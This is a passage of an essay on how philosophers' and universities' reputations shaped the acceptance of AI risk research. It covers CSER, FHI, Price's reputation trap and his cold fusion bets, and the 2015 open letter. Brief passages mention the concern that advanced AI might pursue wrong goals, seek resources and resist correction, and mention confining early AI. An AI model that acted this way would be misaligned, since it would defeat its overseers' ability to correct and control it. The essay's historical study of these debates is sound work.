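Their lack of expertise matters most where the argument depends on engineering, such as how soon machines will match people and whether they can keep improving themselves. But the experts forecast badly too. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that a machine able to describe the content of a picture would take at least twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions, although Poggio replied that it didn't understand what it saw. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told Bostrom to expect AI "no sooner than 2070", which in 2026 looks much too late. Conitzer recalled that most researchers had dismissed the work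 behind deep learning until it succeeded, and thought nobody could accurately predict AI as far ahead as the end of the century.

This doesn't make philosophers any better at forecasting. If nobody can forecast that far ahead, neither the researchers' reassurances nor the philosophers' predictions of disaster had any basis, and the dispute is again about who has the burden of proof.

Asking the experts would not have settled the question, because they disagreed. In September 2016 Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. About six weeks later Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that they were worried. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites both articles, along with many others from 2016.

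People who know how to build AI may not know the arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 63 per cent were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's claim about goals and resources, and 58 per cent with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. Respondents who knew such concepts tended to see more risk. The paper suggests that unfamiliarity causes much of the scepticism, but the causation could as easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

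The philosophers' best defence was that many of the questions were about what a machine would value, what minds are, and how to act on guesses, rather than about engineering. Conitzer's article supports them with an account of a workshop in Phoenix, where the physicist Max Tegmark asked a panel whether they would want a greatly improved virtual assistant to be conscious, other things being equal, and whether they would want it to feel pain. Nobody addressed the question about consciousness. Some people in the room thought pain might help the machine learn, but nobody mentioned what philosophers had written about conscious experience.

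Consciousness was probably the philosophical topic least relevant to AI risk. Chalmers had measured intelligence by behaviour so that his argument would not depend on consciousness. Philosophers contributed more through Hume's view that a very clever being need not have good values, and through Ord's account of how far to trust a safety argument. AI researchers could have worked out these ideas themselves, but they had little training or incentive to do so. According to Conitzer, a typical AI course spends a little time on philosophical puzzles and then moves on to programs that play games such as Connect Four.

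Training in ethics gave nobody much authority either. The moral philosopher Peter Railton (2022) opened a lecture on AI at Oxford by warning his audience that they were entering an "expertise free zone", because moral philosophers had no particular training in the area.

Philosophers also disagreed with one another. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), Luciano Floridi compared the future of AI to a dark room in which people imagine monsters, and advised them to turn on the light. His evidence was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had absorbed abuse from Twitter users and was praising Hitler by the time the company withdrew it after 16 hours. Floridi wanted people to forget about science fiction and deal with the actual problems of AI. But the advocates were themselves asking for the future of AI to be investigated, and one bad chatbot was poor evidence about what else that future might hold.

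Bostrom wanted philosophers to acquire a polymath's knowledge, and in *Superintelligence* he suggested that they put off some of their "eternal questions" and concentrate on getting humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence. Conitzer wasn't sure anyone could leave those questions out, and it is hard to see how people could choose a machine's goals without some view about what is worth wanting.

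After the talk in Phoenix, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of the structure of DNA by thinking only about how somebody might abuse it. Conitzer called this an excellent point and expected some of the current fears to prove unfounded. But he also expected risks that nobody had noticed yet, and thought the people who knew most about AI could not be complacent. He was already working with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke, on how machines might make ethical decisions, such as what a self-driving car should do when somebody is likely to get hurt.

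## How the advocates thought reputation worked

Bostrom and Price thought that scholars avoided AI risk partly for fear of looking foolish. Bostrom told Khatchadourian in 2015 that the subject had traditionally been "occupied by cranks". He had in mind popular media, science fiction and perhaps the retired physicist who can no longer do serious work and writes a popular book instead. He said academics did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot" people. If he was right, a good argument might not be enough to draw academics to the subject, but they might take it up if somebody respectable did so first.

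AI researchers had a further reason to be careful, because their own field had once been disreputable. Khatchadourian recounts that after the field's early promises failed, academics and their funders avoided the term "AI". Researchers turned to narrower problems such as vision and speech, and it came to seem silly to ask what would happen if the field achieved its original aim. Researchers who had spent years living down exaggerated claims about thinking machines presumably did not want to be associated with even bigger ones.

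### The Terminator headlines

When Cambridge announced CSER in November 2012, Price, using almost the same word as Bostrom, admitted that people tended to regard AI risk as "a flakey concern" (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, Associated Press). He said the founders were trying to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community".

Press coverage did little to help the subject's reputation. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a photograph of the robot from *The Terminator* and described Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the films. HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* mentioned killer robots in its first sentence, and The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) added "believe it or not". Price himself worried about machines that were indifferent to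 people.

In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on LessWrong, a reader counted the film references in 16 news stories. Eight stories had a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only *New Scientist* had neither a Terminator picture nor any mention of Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

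CSER's founders had wanted publicity. A project manager at Bostrom's institute, who gave his name in the discussion as Sean and was presumably Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, described a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign. He disliked some of the coverage but was glad that the term "existential risk" was getting out. The person who started the discussion noticed that Bostrom's institute and the Singularity Institute seldom got this much attention. CSER had not yet published anything, so the reputations of Cambridge and Martin Rees probably explain much of the difference.

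### The silliness heuristic

Anders Sandberg analysed this coverage in December 2012, in the Practical Ethics post that compared asteroids with demons. His explanation, as one might expect of a neuroscientist, is more psychology than philosophy. He thought that most people do not weigh a strange claim at all. They look at its surface, decide that it is silly and move on, a habit he called the silliness heuristic. A claim can strike them as silly in four ways:

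- **Epistemic:** it looks obviously false, offends common sense, seems wildly improbable or lacks the support of credible experts.
- **Practical:** nothing would change for the listener if it were true.
- **Social:** people of low status believe it, or it has the wrong image, so the listener would look foolish for considering it.
- **Political:** it has few supporters, discussing it might harm the community, or it violates something people hold sacred.

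Only epistemic silliness bears on whether the claim is true. Even there, Sandberg thought, people rarely estimate a probability, and they mention the lack of experts mainly to end the conversation. Anything associated with a silly idea also begins to look silly, much as disgust spreads by association. He granted that dismissing ideas that seem silly filters out a lot of nonsense. But people learned the habit from familiar kinds of nonsense, so it is unreliable for unprecedented dangers.

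A commenter who had worked on risk analysis for large infrastructure projects reported the same behaviour there. Colleagues quickly dismissed "silly" risks, even though a bridge failure can be catastrophic. Someone replied that when such a risk happens, people call it a black swan, and that they sometimes admit they dismissed it but never that they laughed at it.

Sandberg had no experiment to support his theory, but Hill's column in a local Canadian newspaper, *Robot uprising to be studied*, showed much the reaction he described. Hill had read in the BBC's report that the centre would study biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. He found three of the four "perfectly reasonable" and wondered whether the other was like science fiction, "mildly paranoid" or something ruder.

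Sandberg thought press coverage reinforced this habit. Reporters look for contrast, and staid old Cambridge studying a wild future threat makes a good story. They illustrate it with images everybody knows, even if the researchers have explained that the real danger is quite different. Then they copy one another, as The Next Web and Hill both did when they relied on the BBC. Readers, including other journalists, form their idea of the subject from these stories, and that idea shapes the next story. Cambridge's prestige therefore got the story into the news in November 2012 and also made it funnier.

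Researchers who want to escape this loop had four options, in Sandberg's view, and he found something wrong with each:

1. They can be boring. "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" would never attract a picture of a robot, but it would not attract the public or a funder either.
2. They can talk only to important people. But important people use the same heuristic, and are often more worried than others about social and political silliness.
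3. They can play down everything radical. They will then avoid the unexpected ideas that good research should aim for, and soon spend much of their time trying to silence colleagues who mention them.
4. They can start with something sensible and lead people one step at a time to a conclusion they would once have found silly. Sandberg thought this was perhaps the best method, but it does not fit into a sound bite and may take a lifetime.

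Chalmers's numbered premises and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* are examples of the fourth method. Bostrom used the third when he avoided the topic of existential risk at the Royal Society in 2015. A press campaign in the name of a famous university doesn't fit any of the four, but Sandberg's theory gives some reason to think it might work. If association with silly things makes an idea silly, association with Trinity College might make it more respectable.

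### CSER as a counterweight

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls telling Rees in the spring of 2012 that some of the subjects they wanted to study were regarded as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be neglected because of their reputation. From then on, the founders thought of CSER as a "reputational counterweight" that would use the reputations of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to nudge neglected subjects away from the fringes.

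Price wanted this counterweight to get the subjects a hearing, not to endorse them. Researchers could then decide which risks needed attention and which "could safely be left on the sidelines". In its funding application to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, CSER compared the work to fishing with a wide net, and expected many of the dangers to turn out to be negligible. Ordinary science also sorts good ideas from bad ones eventually, but with an extreme risk that might be too late.

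In April 2017 the centre held a workshop at Trinity on risk and the culture of science. The organisers asked whether science needed a "Maverick Room", where people with unconventional views would be safe from its "immune system". The mavericks they invited worked on AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. If Sandberg was right about how silliness spreads, grouping AI risk with the other topics could have made it look silly too.

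### The reputation trap

Price set out the theory behind the counterweight in an essay for the online magazine Aeon in December 2015, which he reprinted in his 2022 paper. A reputation trap works like this:

1. A subject gets a bad name, perhaps because scientists rejected it too quickly.
2. The bad name is contagious. Anyone who approaches the subject with an open mind risks losing standing.
3. People outside the trap therefore don't look at the evidence, and nobody listens to the evidence of people inside it, because they are already disreputable.
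4. The bad name can then survive even if the original reason for it has gone.

It is also disreputable to ask whether the barrier is in the wrong place, so science may be unable to notice its own mistake.

Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, Price thought such barriers usually help by letting scientists get on with ordinary work, so he did not want to abolish them. But they sometimes delay a good idea, as they did when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The two eventually won a Nobel Prize, but patients presumably waited longer than necessary for better treatment. Price thought a barrier becomes dangerous when wrongly dismissing an idea would have very serious consequences. He saw the neglect of extreme risks this way, although his example in the essay was cold fusion.

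### A bet on cold fusion

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. They had used an electric current to load palladium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. If they were right, they had found a cheap source of clean energy. Most of the laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed, and within months cold fusion had become a standard example of bad science.

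Price became interested in cold fusion again in 2011, when a physicist friend joked on Facebook about how many laws of physics people were breaking in Italy. One team there had reported particles that travelled faster than light, and an engineer called Andrea Rossi claimed to have a cold fusion reactor, the E-Cat, that produced useful amounts of heat. The friend found the particle claim less implausible because it came from respectable scientists. Price thought Rossi's claim was more plausible on the physics, since atomic nuclei contain enormous energy and he knew of no conclusive argument that it couldn't be released at low temperatures. They bet a dinner on it. The faster-than-light result soon turned out to be an error caused by a loose optical cable.

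By the time he wrote the Aeon essay, Price thought Rossi was doing well. He cited two favourable tests by Swedish and Italian physicists, reports of similar results from Russia and China, an American patent, and a trial of a large reactor in Florida. Tom Darden, an industrialist from North Carolina, had invested in Rossi's work. Price acknowledged that fraud or a large measurement error was still possible. But he suspected it was too late to dismantle the trap, because "the horse is already in the process of bolting".

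He had begun by giving physics more weight than reputation, but much of this evidence was about reputation. He stressed that the testers' scientific credentials were "not in doubt" and that the investor was "respectable". He should have been more careful here, given the theory about how badly reputation can mislead people.

The biologist Jerry Coyne replied the same month in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He thought scientists had rejected cold fusion because they had repeatedly failed to reproduce it and because it conflicted with theory. He also argued that there was an "anti-reputation trap", since the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. Price had compared the scientific establishment to the cardinals who condemned Galileo, and Coyne answered that real cranks far outnumber neglected Galileos.

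Coyne's best evidence came from the physicist Ethan Siegel, who had examined one of the tests in 2014. Rossi had helped to load the fuel, start and stop the reactor, and remove the powder. All six testers had worked on his devices or taken part in earlier tests. One of the reports Price cited had found changes in the composition of the fuel, which would be poor evidence if the inventor had handled it. Coyne concluded that the device might be "a gigantic hoax".

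The point about the Nobel Prize is weaker than it looks, because a prize rewards only the person who succeeds, while everyone who tries loses standing. A sensible young scientist who thinks success unlikely will still stay away. But Siegel's points about the test aren't about reputation, so appealing to the reputation trap doesn't rebut them.

### What became of Rossi

According to Price, the year-long test of the device ended in the spring of 2016, and the expert appointed to validate it reported that the device produced many times more energy as heat than it consumed. Darden's company, Industrial Heat, did not believe the result and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued. The documents released before the court trial did not inspire confidence, and the two sides settled in 2017. Price saw a new version of the device in Stockholm that November and was not impressed. By March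 2019 he wrote that there was "evidence of dishonesty", especially in how Rossi had dealt with Industrial Heat, though he still saw some reason to think that Rossi might have something.

After the essay, Price made more bets at long odds with critics, some of them from Silicon Valley's rationalist community. He would win if Rossi or a second inventor, Robert Godes of Brillouin Energy in Berkeley, produced fairly convincing evidence of excess heat within three years. In March 2019 he thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Brillouin had done so. A few months later, three physicists judging the bets ruled against him on both inventors.

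The judges were more open to a weaker claim, that cold fusion deserved serious attention. Price had suggested that, given the stakes, a 5 per cent chance that it was real would be enough to justify such attention. His critics accepted the principle but put the probability much lower. Many people in the rationalist community were used to defending unpopular ideas because they already took AI risk seriously, but they still saw no reason to defend this one.

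Losing the bets did not make Price much more cautious. In the 2022 paper he reproduced a timeline from the website of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that reported steady progress with similar reactors, and asked readers how they would explain it. He thought deception was "vanishingly unlikely" and gave gross error a probability of less than 20 per cent, which left at least 80 per cent for the claims being true. Much the same reasoning would have favoured Rossi in 2015. Price also quoted a Japanese business website's forecast of a prototype boiler in 2022 and a commercial one in 2023. Four years after his paper, he and two co-authors were still writing about what would happen if Clean Planet or another group released a working prototype.

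All this is evidence of poor judgement about particular inventors, and Price's principle could still be right. But a counterweight also needs good judgement, because somebody has to decide which disreputable ideas a university should lend its reputation to.

Price's theory also makes it too easy to discount critics. In the Aeon essay he told readers that if they thought him flakey without having studied the evidence, their reaction was a symptom of the trap. In 2017, an annual collection of Australian science writing considered an updated version of the essay, but a physicist on the committee vetoed it. Price took this as another example of the trap. He may have been right, but Rossi's case collapsed that year, and the physicist could have had good reasons for keeping the essay out.

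### The later defence

Price still defends cold fusion research. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) do so without relying on Rossi. They accuse the scientists and editors who dismissed the field of three mistakes, with differing confidence. They are nearly certain that the dismissal was reckless, given what the world stood to lose if cold fusion was real. They think it highly probable that scientists threw away some interesting new science. They consider the chance that the world missed an important technology "significant" but hard to assess.

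The argument about the failed replications is the most persuasive. Fleischmann and Pons had published too few details for anyone to repeat their experiment exactly, so most of the laboratories that reported failing to replicate it had done something different. Fleischmann and Pons said that only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes produced excess heat. A well-known team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested just one, so it had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of finding nothing even if the effect was real.

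But this defence protects false claims as well as true ones. The US Department of Energy's panel recognised this in 1989, when it wrote that supporters could discount any failed experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons". More than thirty years later, there was still no experiment that any competent laboratory could reproduce on demand. Two of the history's writers belong to an MIT team in a government programme on the subject, and the writers call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased.

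The paper also illustrates the limits of prestige with two physicists whose reputations suffered more from cold fusion than the field gained from their involvement. Julian Schwinger, one of the most famous physicists of his time, was already a Nobel laureate when he proposed a mechanism for cold fusion in 1989. The leading journal *Physical Review Letters* rejected his paper with what he called contempt, and he resigned from the American Physical Society. His biographers later attributed his interest partly to sympathy for the underdog. Robert Duncan examined some experiments for the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2009 and found the excess heat "quite real". An Ivy League professor then called him in anger, and Duncan concluded that the broadcast had hurt his reputation, at least with that professor.

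Google had more success. From about 2015 it paid some 30 researchers to look at cold fusion again, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of it. Other funders supported research anyway. The European Union gave nearly €4 million to a project whose official description mentioned Google's work, and a US energy agency later gave about $10 million to eight projects. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that his group "got our impetus from the Google paper". Messinger and colleagues conclude, with "a resounding 'yes'", that Google's reputation gave other researchers cover.

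Google probably succeeded where Schwinger failed because it brought money as well as a respected name, because it came thirty years after the worst of the ridicule, and because its researchers did not have to believe in cold fusion to study it. Price had wanted something close to this from CSER. The case is also a warning, because funders responded to a respected company having looked at cold fusion, even though its experiments had found nothing. They would presumably have done the same if the whole field rested on a mistake.

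Price replies that a mistake of this kind is minor compared with missing a source of clean energy. One of Coyne's readers gave the usual answer that there are always more research proposals than money, so a funder also has to consider how likely each one is to succeed. Reputation is limited in the same way. If Cambridge gives a hearing to ten strange ideas and nine turn out to be worthless, people will have less reason to listen to the tenth.

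Prestige may also follow interest in a subject rather than create it. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion, a reader recalled Robin Hanson's argument that famous academics avoid long shots and take over a topic once it becomes fashionable. On this view, the involvement of Rees and Cambridge was a sign that AI risk was already becoming respectable.

A working boiler could one day settle whether cold fusion is possible, regardless of anyone's reputation. AI risk had no such test in 2012, because nobody could build a superintelligent machine to find out whether it was dangerous. A scholar who took up the subject because Oxford or Cambridge had done so might wait decades to learn whether that trust was justified.

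## Did their reputations make others willing to engage?

In the University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement of CSER, Price suggested that there was no better place than Cambridge to give technological risks the "academic respectability" they deserved. Just over two years later, many of the world's best-known AI researchers signed a public letter about keeping AI beneficial, and hundreds of academics applied for money to study how to do so. Price's plan seemed to have worked, though AI systems had also improved faster than researchers expected, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stuart Russell were all issuing warnings too.

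To credit the philosophers' reputations, you would want to find people who had shown no interest in AI risk, took it up after a respected philosopher did, and did so partly because of who that philosopher was. Many people took it up after a respected philosopher did, but it is much harder to find anyone who clearly meets the other two conditions as well.

### Commentators and advisers

Chalmers's paper on the singularity seems the most likely case of a philosopher's reputation making others willing to engage. The paper drew commentaries from Dennett, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the psychologist Susan Blackmore and others known for work on other subjects. The collection grew out of his plenary lecture at a consciousness conference. The organisers would hardly have given that slot to someone from the Singularity Institute, so Chalmers's standing probably got the subject a hearing there.

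Some of the commentators, such as Dennett, were drawn more by Chalmers than by AI. Others, including Bostrom, Hanson, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had already been writing about superintelligent machines for years. Only four of the 25 authors Awret names are among the first 112 people to sign the open letter of January 2015: Bostrom, Goertzel, Roman Yampolskiy and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. Yampolskiy had used his commentary to work out Chalmers's suggestion of confining early AI to a virtual world. Shanahan became an adviser to CSER and later led a branch of Price's Leverhulme Centre. If Chalmers drew anyone further into the subject, it was most likely these two, although both were AI researchers and may have had reasons of their own.

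CSER collected advisers before it had any staff. A copy of its list from about September 2013, which a reader posted on a forum about influenza under the title *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, has fourteen names:

| Field | Advisers |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers, Tim Crane, Jane Heal |
| Computing and AI | Sean Holden, Dana Scott, Murray Shanahan |
| Science policy | David Cleevely, Robert Doubleday |
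| Genetics | George Church |
| Physics | Max Tegmark |
| Public understanding of risk | David Spiegelhalter |
| Law and public policy | Jonathan Wiener |
| Venture capital | Hermann Hauser |

Philosophers are the largest group on the list, but none of the four is a good example of someone drawn in by another philosopher's reputation. Crane and Heal were Price's colleagues at Cambridge, and Bostrom and Chalmers were already advocates. Tegmark, a physicist, had written with Bostrom about collider disasters eight years earlier. The people on the list had not necessarily begun to worry about AI, since the centre also studied biotechnology and climate change.

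Newspaper readers may hardly have noticed the philosophers. The Independent reported in 2013 that Rees was leading the initiative, and named Hawking and Robert May, a former government chief scientist, before Price. Hawking isn't on the copied list, but he had joined the board by about then, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Khatchadourian, an independent observer, thought that institutes like CSER had brought "an additional gloss of respectability" to the ideas in Bostrom's book. This supports Price's theory, but Khatchadourian's example of a person with credentials was Rees, an astrophysicist.

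The economist Partha Dasgupta was one of four eminent applicants in the centre's bid for European Research Council money, which got a serious reading but no funding. He later chaired CSER, but did not take up AI. In its submission to the national research assessment, the University of Cambridge singled out his work with the Vatican, where he helped to organise a workshop and then urged the Pope to speak about climate change.

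First-hand testimony would be better evidence than lists of names, but people seldom say they took up a subject because someone respectable had. The best-documented convert among the academics is Price himself, who was convinced by a programmer. Bostrom told Ough about a man with a doctorate from Yale Law School who came to FHI as an unpaid intern to do office chores, and who "could have just walked into the most prestigious law firms in Manhattan". FHI plainly attracted some very able people, but it is unclear from the story whether this man came for Oxford's name, Bostrom's name or the ideas.

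### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, whose founders included Tegmark and Tallinn, held a private conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. CSER helped organise it and Tallinn paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post by CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities institute that housed CSER. The guests included AI researchers, legal scholars and people working on AI risk. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that these people were not usually in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights. Tegmark said that people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session began.

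The letter that came out of the meeting, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. Its signatories expected AI to bring enormous benefits, asked for research on how to avoid its pitfalls, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. The only precedent they named was the Asilomar panel, which had been sceptical about such ideas.

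More than 70 people had signed the open letter on AI research by 11 January 2015, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Nearly 7,000 had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue, and the Future of Life Institute now counts 11,251 signatures.

*AI Magazine* printed the 112 earliest signatories in order. Only five are professional philosophers: Price (44th), Bostrom (45th), Ord (56th), Vincent Müller (60th) and James Moor (111th). Including people who worked partly in philosophy, such as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, would still leave the share small. Chalmers isn't among the 112. Russell comes first, followed by Tom Dietterich, who was then president of AAAI, and by Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the Asilomar panel. An AI researcher unsure whether it was safe to sign would have seen those names long before any philosopher's.

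Oren Etzioni and Moshe Vardi also signed early, though both, like Dietterich, publicly criticised Bostrom's ideas or the debate around them. So a signature shows that someone thought research on safe and useful AI was worthwhile, but not that they found Bostrom convincing. Sandberg had warned advocates against playing down everything radical, but in this case doing so persuaded the leaders of the field to sign the same letter as Yudkowsky.

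### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk said he agreed with the researchers, and he did not mention philosophers.

Elon Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before his 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, and he was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre, as CSER (2015) noted when it welcomed the gift. He was probably worried about AI before the institute's open letter was written, perhaps partly because of Bostrom's book. The researchers' signatures on the letter made the gift easier to defend.

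The institute invited proposals soon after the donation, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. About 300 applicants responded, and Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives the number of successful projects as 37. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for law, economics, ethics and policy. The largest grant, about $1.5 million, was for a joint centre run by Bostrom's and Price's institutes. The University of Oxford wrote in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that FHI's growth "follows" Bostrom's best-selling book, though it is probably not safe to claim that the book caused the growth.

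One of the grants from Musk's gift paid Conitzer, an AI researcher, and Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher, to work together on machine ethics, though that problem arises well before superintelligence.

The 300 applications are good evidence that researchers were no longer too embarrassed to put their names to AI safety. They are weaker evidence that the applicants had come to share Bostrom's fears, because academics are used to describing their work in terms funders will like.

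### Better machines and other famous people

Deep learning began to work well between the Asilomar and Puerto Rico meetings. Researchers had struggled with it for decades, but from about 2010 they had far more data and cheap processors made for video games. In 2013 DeepMind published a program that had learned seven Atari games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all earlier programs at six of them and played three better than people. By 2015, Google's network misclassified 4.8 per cent of the photographs in a standard test, slightly fewer than the 5 per cent for people.

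Russell told Khatchadourian that almost everyone he talked to had seen progress they didn't expect. He mentioned a video of a four-legged robot quickly regaining its balance after a designer tries to kick it over. Tom Mitchell, who had been on the Asilomar panel, had felt 25 years earlier that there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew about building intelligence, but he no longer felt that way.

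The progress of deep learning fits the timing of the shift in AI researchers' attitudes better than the philosophers' reputations do. Bostrom had been running an Oxford institute for more than three years when the Asilomar panel met, and the panel was still sceptical. Chalmers published his paper in 2010, and there is little sign that it changed many AI researchers' minds in the next two years. Selman gave better machine perception as the main reason for the later shift.

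Progress in AI doesn't fully explain what people worried about. A program that can play Atari games is a reason to expect more capable machines, but little reason to fear that they will pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. Someone who knew only about the program might have worried about jobs or surveillance instead. Bostrom and others had already worked out the argument about goals when researchers began to wonder what success would mean. If researchers got the worry from them, the philosophers influenced them through their arguments, which would have been just as good coming from someone without a chair at Oxford.

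It is harder to say whether the philosophers' reputations drew Russell in. As co-author of the standard textbook, he had more authority among AI researchers than any philosopher, and he was already speaking about the danger in 2013, the year before *Superintelligence* came out, including at FHI's conference. He and Peter Singer joined the Cambridge centre's advisers together, according to CSER's *Advisory board additions*. He also defended Bostrom, telling Khatchadourian that as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real. The philosophers gave Russell an audience and some of his arguments, but he probably did more for their reputations than they did for his, because he gave them credibility in a field where they had little.

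In May 2014 Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek called for more research on the possible risks of AI. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted that the first three were all on CSER's advisory board, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of Hawking's fame neatly from that of Price's centre. Price and his co-founders must have made it easier for the three to find each other by bringing them onto one board, but Hawking could get press coverage without a philosopher's help.

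The warnings from Musk and Gates are hard to separate from Bostrom's influence, since both men recommended his book. Gates said in a talk in China that he couldn't understand how people failed to see "what a huge challenge this is". The two businessmen reached millions of people who would not have read analytic philosophy. They may already have been worried, but Bostrom had given them a serious book to recommend, published by Oxford University Press.

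### "Undeserved credibility"

Fame also had drawbacks. Khatchadourian found in 2015 that it was difficult to take a public position in the middle of the debate, partly because *Superintelligence* had helped to polarise it. Oxford and Cambridge's backing did not end the ridicule, since the comparisons with Frankenstein and with overpopulation on Mars came after they had given it.

In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. Seven years earlier the association's panel had discussed his subject without him, so the invitation was progress. Conitzer, who attended, wrote that no speaker in recent memory had been more controversial. Several researchers complained on social media that the conference had given Bostrom an "undeserved credibility". Others urged people to keep an open mind, although Conitzer saw none of them endorse the ideas. Most people were indifferent and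 went back to their research.

Like Price, the critics believed that a respected institution could make an idea respectable by giving it a platform, and they thought this idea hadn't earned it. Their complaint, though meant to prevent a reputational effect, is some of the best evidence that AI researchers took such effects seriously.

Conitzer, like Khatchadourian, attributed the resistance partly to the field's years of disrepute. He also thought money was a factor. While the Phoenix conference was going on, someone at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science proposed spending 10 per cent of the AI research budget on studying AI's effects on society. Researchers who were short of money had little reason to welcome the proposal.

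The stigma lasted for years. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reports that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called the risk of extinction "just science fiction" in a public debate in June 2023. He suspects that some people who work on AI ethics began opening their talks with a dismissive remark about the *Terminator* films to appear sensible, and repeated it so often that they came to believe AI safety was silly. He admits this is speculation, and he is on the other side of the dispute. But his account resembles what Sandberg noticed in the newspapers in 2012, and it suggests that such dismissals continued despite ten years of university backing.

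### FHI and the Oxford philosophers

According to Ough, Bostrom's reputation did not help him in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, even though FHI belonged to it. A don from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, thought the faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute had also grown larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

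Most of this testimony comes from FHI's side or from people Ough does not name. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university gave Ough only the statement it had already published. Still, the contrast with Cambridge is clear. Cambridge entered CSER's influence on policy under philosophy in the national research assessment, so its philosophers were willing to take credit for it.

FHI's staff thought Oxford's name was worth a lot of trouble. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Senior staff considered leaving the university but valued the connection too much.

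FHI caused some of the trouble itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university stopped FHI from hiring in late 2020. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford.

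Bostrom's personal reputation suffered badly in January 2023, when he published an email he had sent to the extropians mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic, Émile Torres, had found it. In the email, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear the remark. He published it with an apology in which he called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but added that he was no expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Some of his staff disliked the apology, and Torres and other critics treated it as further evidence that longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority, was a hateful form of eugenics. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought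 his apology was sincere.

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The university's public statement gives no specific reason, but Bostrom told Ough that officials had said they lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. FHI's staff blamed the faculty's hostility and bureaucracy, and one former member wondered whether colleagues were jealous. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, thought Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden the signs of trouble. The institute had also suffered from its links with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency businessman who had planned to give large sums to work on the long-term future before his companies collapsed in late 2022. Ord called the closure "over-determined" at a pub gathering that staff remember as FHI's wake.

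Ord is probably right. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the institute's decline, though it must have made the institute harder to save. The closure also doesn't show that the faculty rejected the subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, was in the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the faculty for big-picture thinking about AI.

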